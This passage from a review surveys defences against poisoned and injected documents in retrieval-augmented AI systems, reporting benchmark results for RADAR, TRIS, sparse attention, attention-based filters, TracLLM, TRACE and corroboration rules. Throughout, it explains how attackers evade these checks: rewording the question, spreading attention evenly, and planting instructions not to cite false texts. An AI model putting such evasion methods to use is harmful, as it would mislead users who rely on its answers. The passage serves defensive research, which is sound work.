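With one injection at rank 1, attacks against RADAR succeeded 5% of the time for DeepSeek, 13% for GPT-4o and 7% for Grok-4-fast, all lower rates than with ReliabilityRAG. RADAR's gentler weighting may be one reason, but it also considers all 50 documents instead of a sample. RADAR had less of an advantage against several injections. Attacks with injections at ranks 1, 2 and 3 succeeded on 30% of questions, slightly more than with RobustRAG.

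### The cost of answering many times

All three systems are slower than ordinary RAG because the model answers from many documents or pairs before it writes the final answer. On one graphics processor, ReliabilityRAG raised Mistral-7B's median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten documents, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds with 50. The contradiction test took at most 0.04 seconds, and the search for the largest set took less.

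The delay was much longer in the tests by Chen and colleagues. With DeepSeek and ten documents, ordinary RAG took 2 seconds and each of the three defences took 21. With 50 documents, ReliabilityRAG took 43 seconds, RADAR 87 and RobustRAG 94. These times are close to what the defences would take if the system requested the separate answers one after another, at about two seconds each. Requesting them at the same time would shorten the wait, but the developer would still pay for every answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could write the separate answers, though it might miss subtler attacks.

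### Rank as a signal of trust

The two research groups that first developed these defences shared three members but disagreed about whether search rank is evidence of reliability. Xiang and colleagues rejected rank as evidence because attackers can manipulate it, and RobustRAG's guarantee holds wherever the false passage appears. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades making rankings harder to manipulate, so attackers can obtain a low rank much more easily than a high one. If so, ignoring rank would waste a protection that the search engine already provides.

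Their experiments don't test this argument, because the researchers placed the false documents at chosen ranks. The results show what happens when an attack reaches a given rank, but not how hard that rank is to reach. Shen and colleagues also reordered Google's results with a reranker that scores relevance, because the results contained only short snippets, often cut off. A relevance score doesn't include any information a search engine has about a site's reputation or attempts at manipulation, so a misleading page can score highly, as Amiraz and colleagues found.

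The argument is weaker for obscure subjects and for pages that users can edit. In a company's own document store, rank may measure only similarity to the question. Shen and colleagues note that other collections may offer better signals, such as citation counts and publication venue for academic papers.

A developer who weights sources by rank has to decide how steeply the weights should fall. Steeper weights give more protection against attacks low in the list and less against attacks at the top. When Shen and colleagues replaced the 0.9 rule with weights that fall linearly, accuracy rose slightly under attacks at rank 1 and fell slightly under attacks at ranks 25 and 50.

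### How large a false minority can be

A majority of honest documents may not be enough when a system combines documents before comparing. If it samples them in pairs and honest documents hold 60% of the weight, just 36% of pairs contain only honest documents. For more than half of the pairs to do so, false documents must hold less than about 29% of the weight.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, use a similar majority without relying on rank. Their system forms every possible group of a fixed size from the retrieved texts, represents each group as a vector, and picks the group whose vector is closest to more than half of the others. Its guarantee applies only if clean groups, those without false texts, outnumber the rest. Ten texts form 45 groups of two, and 28 of these are clean if two texts are false. If three are false, only 21 are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies.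 With groups of three, two false texts are enough to rule it out.

PRA-RAG compares vectors, which avoids the computation needed to generate separate answers. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, it kept accuracy at 71% and the attack success rate at 1% on a standard set of search questions. Its guarantee limits how far false texts can move the selected vector, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Two texts that name different mountains as the world's highest can have similar vectors, so a small shift may still change the answer.

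Defences that compare sources can fail even when false texts are in the minority. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a defence that screens documents, reorders them by trust and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. They had expected it to work as long as false texts made up less than half of what the models read, but the measured limit was about 21% in one document collection, 25% in another and 56% in a third.

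The vote failed because all three models read the same passages together, so the false passages could mislead all of them. In tests where the attack succeeded almost every time, agreement among the models reached 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, makes the votes independent, while using different models does not. ReliabilityRAG has this independence when it chooses documents from a short list, but it produces its final answer from all the chosen documents together, so a false document that survives the selection can still mislead the model.

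Agreement can also produce a wrong answer without an attack. Chen and colleagues describe a question about who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, which Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared. Many of the retrieved documents described the winners unclearly, and several of the separate answers named only Ressa. RADAR treated that incomplete answer as the consensus and rejected the full one. In another case, only one retrieved document was informative, and an attack at rank 1 was enough to make RADAR give the false answer.

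Questions with several defensible answers cause a related problem. If ten pages disagree about whether a policy worked, the largest set that agrees may represent one school of thought, and the defence would remove the other pages as if they were false. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect several large groups of highly ranked documents and either summarise each view or ask the user what they meant.

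## Defences that limit or trace the influence of a single passage

Comparing separate answers requires running the model many times, and it works badly when only one or two passages address the question. Other defences keep the usual single prompt but remove suspicious passages, restrict how passages interact inside the model, or trace which text is influencing the answer. Developers can also require a search agent to find a second source before it relies on a claim.

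### Screening the retrieved passages

Many RAG systems already include a reranker, which can demote a text whose vector is close to the question's but which answers the question poorly. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that rerankers trained only on ordinary data stop many known poisoning attacks but not stronger ones.

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, added dedicated filters between the retriever and the language model. Their system checks the retrieved texts, normally 50 of them, in up to three steps:

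1. A second model turns each text into a vector, and a program sorts the vectors into three groups. The system keeps the largest group.
2. The system compares the opening of each remaining text with the question and discards texts whose wording is nearly the same. Many known attacks repeat the question so that the retriever ranks them highly.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, summarises each text's claim and drops any text that strongly contradicts its own answer. By default, this step runs only when the first two disagree.

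The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 questions per set and five false texts planted for each question. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one document.

| Questions | Accuracy, no attack or defence | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 33% | 74% | 67% | 3% |
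| HotpotQA | 74% | 13% | 58% | 87% | 14% |
| MS MARCO | 82% | 32% | 76% | 64% | 4% |

Most of this protection comes from the check for repeated questions, which alone cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can evade that check by rewording the question. Against reworded texts, the first two filters left attack success at 32%. Turning on the third filter lowered attack success to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

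In a harsher test of 30 questions, Munir and colleagues placed the false texts at the top of the prompt, regardless of where the retriever had ranked them. The standard attack succeeded on 21 questions without a defence and on three with TRIS. When the false texts reworded the question, the attack succeeded on 20 questions without a defence, 17 with the first two filters and 12 with all three. With so few questions, the drops from 20 to 17 and from 17 to 12 could be due to chance. The test supports the claim that TRIS stops the standard attack even when the false texts come first, but it provides little evidence of how well the third filter handles rewording.

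The third filter can also remove honest texts that differ from what the model learned in training. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded on 31% of questions with all three filters always on, compared with 12% with only the first two. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the third filter kept every text. This avoided false alarms, but it also leaves the model without the filter's protection on recent news, which people often need to search for.

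TRIS failed when the retriever returned only five texts, with attacks succeeding on 85% to 93% of questions. Munir and colleagues blame the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few texts. Another likely reason is that the five planted texts took most or all of the five places, leaving few or no true texts for the filters to keep. When the filters would remove everything, TRIS passes on the unfiltered list.

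When Munir and colleagues tuned RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, it performed about as well as TRIS. In its default form, TRIS made one call to the language model per question, compared with 31 to 36 for RobustRAG.

### Separating passages inside the model

Under the causal mask, earlier documents affect how a model represents later ones. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, prevented this by letting a document's tokens attend only to the instructions and the earlier part of the same document. The tokens of the question and answer come later and can still attend to everything before them. The model can therefore combine documents when it answers, but a false document can't change how the model represents an accurate one.

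The method needs no extra training or model calls. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten documents, one of them false.

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, sparse attention | Attack success, ordinary attention | Attack success, sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35% | 37% | 36% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 74% | 41% | 11% |
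| HotpotQA | 18% | 26% | 66% | 28% |

Attack success fell more than accuracy rose, because the model sometimes replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. The defence was also weaker against several false documents. When three of the ten documents were false, attack success on Natural Questions fell only from 55% to 43%, and accuracy stayed at 20%.

Why the method works so well in these tests is unclear. The single false document came last, just before the question, so it couldn't have affected how the model processed the other documents, even with ordinary attention. The benefit here must have another cause, perhaps that the model could no longer use the other documents when processing the false one. Dekel and colleagues found similar protection when the false document came first or in a random position, where their explanation could apply.

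Sparse attention lowered accuracy when there was no attack. When the models received only the documents needed to answer HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. Brief training on 1,000 examples raised the sparse-attention accuracies to 92%, 79% and 80%, respectively. The models with ordinary attention had no such training, so Llama's 92% doesn't show that sparse attention itself improves accuracy. To use sparse attention, a developer also needs control of the model's attention, which commercial interfaces don't offer.

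### Flagging passages that draw unusual attention

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, left attention unchanged and used it as a warning sign. If one false passage among ten determines the answer, they reasoned, the answer's tokens should give that passage far more attention than the others. They measured each passage's share as

$$\text{share}(z_t) = \frac{a(z_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{k} a(z_u)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad a(z_t) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z_t)} A_{ij}$$

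Here z_t is a passage and k is the number of passages. A_ij is the attention from answer token *i* to prompt token *j*, averaged over all heads and layers. Top_α is the set of α tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. The researchers tried α = 5, α = 10 and a version that counts every token.

The filter calculates the variance of the passages' attention shares, expressed as percentages. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and checks again. It stops when the variance is low enough or it has removed a set number of passages. If nine of ten passages have equal shares, the filter removes the tenth once its share reaches about 25%, compared with the 10% it would have if all ten were equal.

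The tests used five models, three sets of questions and ten passages, one of them false. Without a defence, a poisoning attack and an injection attack together succeeded on average 22% to 33% of the time, depending on the set of questions. The version of the filter that counts every token reduced this to about 7% in all three sets. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average and 8 at worst.

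These results depend on setting the filter to remove at most one passage when exactly one was false. A real system would have to guess how many passages are false. Choudhary and colleagues also made the filter work for GPT-4o, whose internal attention isn't public, by using Mistral-7B's attention instead.

The researchers also designed attacks that spread attention more evenly, which succeeded up to 35% of the time in tests with 20 questions per set. The attacks required access to the model's internals and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computation per question. Choudhary and colleagues don't claim that attention measures causal influence. Averaging attention over all heads can also mislead, as the football example from the work on AT2 showed.

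### Tracing an answer to its source

When someone suspects that an answer is wrong, a tracing tool can look for the text that led to it. Like ContextCite, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measures how the probability of a fixed answer changes as texts are added or removed. To search a long prompt efficiently, it divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores and splits each of those in half. It repeats this until five single texts remain.

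To compute its main score, TracLLM adds the groups one at a time in 20 random orders and records how much each group raises the answer's probability. It then averages only the largest fifth of these increases, because some texts matter only when another text is already present. With 50 texts and the default settings, the search needs roughly 800 runs of the model, including those for two simpler scores it also uses. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of texts, so doubling the list adds about one more round.

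The table compares methods on Natural Questions, with 50 retrieved texts and five planted false texts per question. Every method flagged five texts, so the percentage is both the share of false texts it found and the share of flagged texts that were false.

| Method | Correctly named | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one text at a time | 24% | 32.5 seconds |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 seconds |
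| ContextCite with 500 runs | 83% | 179.5 seconds |
| Giving the model one text at a time | 87% | 1.8 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 seconds |

Removing one text at a time worked poorly because the other false texts still supported the answer, just as either of two museum pages could supply the opening time. Giving the model each text alone avoids this problem and was almost as accurate as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time. But when two texts produced the false answer only in combination, TracLLM found 91% of those texts, while the faster method found 36%.

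When there was only one false text, TracLLM flagged it in 92% of cases across three sets of questions. But it always flagged five texts, so at least four were harmless, and an investigator would have to treat the result as a shortlist to check. Even so, with three false texts per question, removing the flagged texts reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% that Wang and colleagues measured without an attack.

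A stronger model's own citations can also help trace an answer to its sources, but an attacker can tamper with them. When asked to cite the sources of the answer, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the false texts on Natural Questions. This fell to 50% when the false texts also contained an instruction not to cite them.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for influential words before the model answers. TRACE calculates how much a small change to each token in the documents would affect the model's probability of beginning its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It collects the most influential words from each document, leaving out words in the question, and keeps those that recur across documents. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining word or phrase as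 the target, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

TRACE doesn't need to generate an answer. It runs one round of calculations over the documents and another for each candidate phrase, which took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per question on two of the models. In a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned document sets and 13% of clean ones. It identifies words rather than the document responsible, and in 81% of poisoned sets those words included part of the attacker's answer.

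Even a 13% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 has a poisoned set of documents. Among 100,000 questions, TRACE would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen before a more careful check. It also depends on several false documents repeating the same answer, and it was not tested on a single false article.

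### When an honest passage looks suspicious

A passage can dominate an answer because it is misleading, or because it is the only one that answers the question. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens, and nine of ten retrieved pages describe its collection while the tenth gives its opening time. The answer should depend almost entirely on the tenth page, but the attention filter might remove it for that reason. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two honest passages support the right answer. They acknowledge that their filter can't resolve a conflict between a true passage and a false one without outside evidence.

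Whereas the previous defence can flag an honest page that stands alone, TRACE can flag honest pages that agree with each other, because it treats repeated influence as suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 sets of documents in which at least three honest passages directly supported the right answer. Across three models, TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of these tests, and in 31% the words it flagged matched the right answer.

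TracLLM avoids this mistake only because it doesn't assess honesty. It would identify the page behind a correct answer in the same way. The pattern of influence can't show whether the page is true, so someone still has to check.

### Requiring a second source

A search agent can respond to a suspiciously influential page by looking for independent support. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested such a rule on the narrow problem of fake reviews that accuse honest businesses of being unsafe. They instructed the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts making it are closely alike in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but must find independent support before rejecting a business because of it.

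The test covered 450 answers from three models about three kinds of travel service. The instruction cut attack success from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the false hazard in 98.4% of answers, but the share of answers that rejected an honest business fell from 90.9% to 4.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable, at 8.7%.

The attacker in this test didn't adapt to the rule. A more careful one could spread the claim across more accounts and sources and vary the wording to make it seem independently supported. The models received the reviews in their prompts, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would search well for a second source. The rule would also delay a genuine warning from one person until it had support, and Zendel and colleagues didn't measure how often that would cause harm.

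Such a rule works only if the agent can tell independent sources from copies. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a stricter test for citations, which groups the cited sources by where their evidence originated and requires at least two origins. A paraphrase, a second channel of the same organisation or a summary of other outlets' reports does not count as another origin. By this standard, Stoner's website and the Wikipedia paragraph about the invented card-game championship are a single source. So is the chain of pages in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tests agents with an authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both.

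Running more searches doesn't guarantee independent sources, since research agents often return to the same user-edited pages. When Zhang and colleagues tested defences against text planted on such pages, none stopped the attack without making the reports worse.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) describes software that checks whether sources agree before an agent may act. Each of five models ran 80 episodes, 54 of which had an injection in one of five sources. The injections misled every model except Opus 4.8, but the software approved no unsafe action. However, the necessary corroboration existed for only a minority of decisions, even for official sanctions lists, where several authorities may name the same person or company. In the remaining cases, an agent that follows the rule has to decline to act or rely on a single source that its developer has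 chosen to trust.
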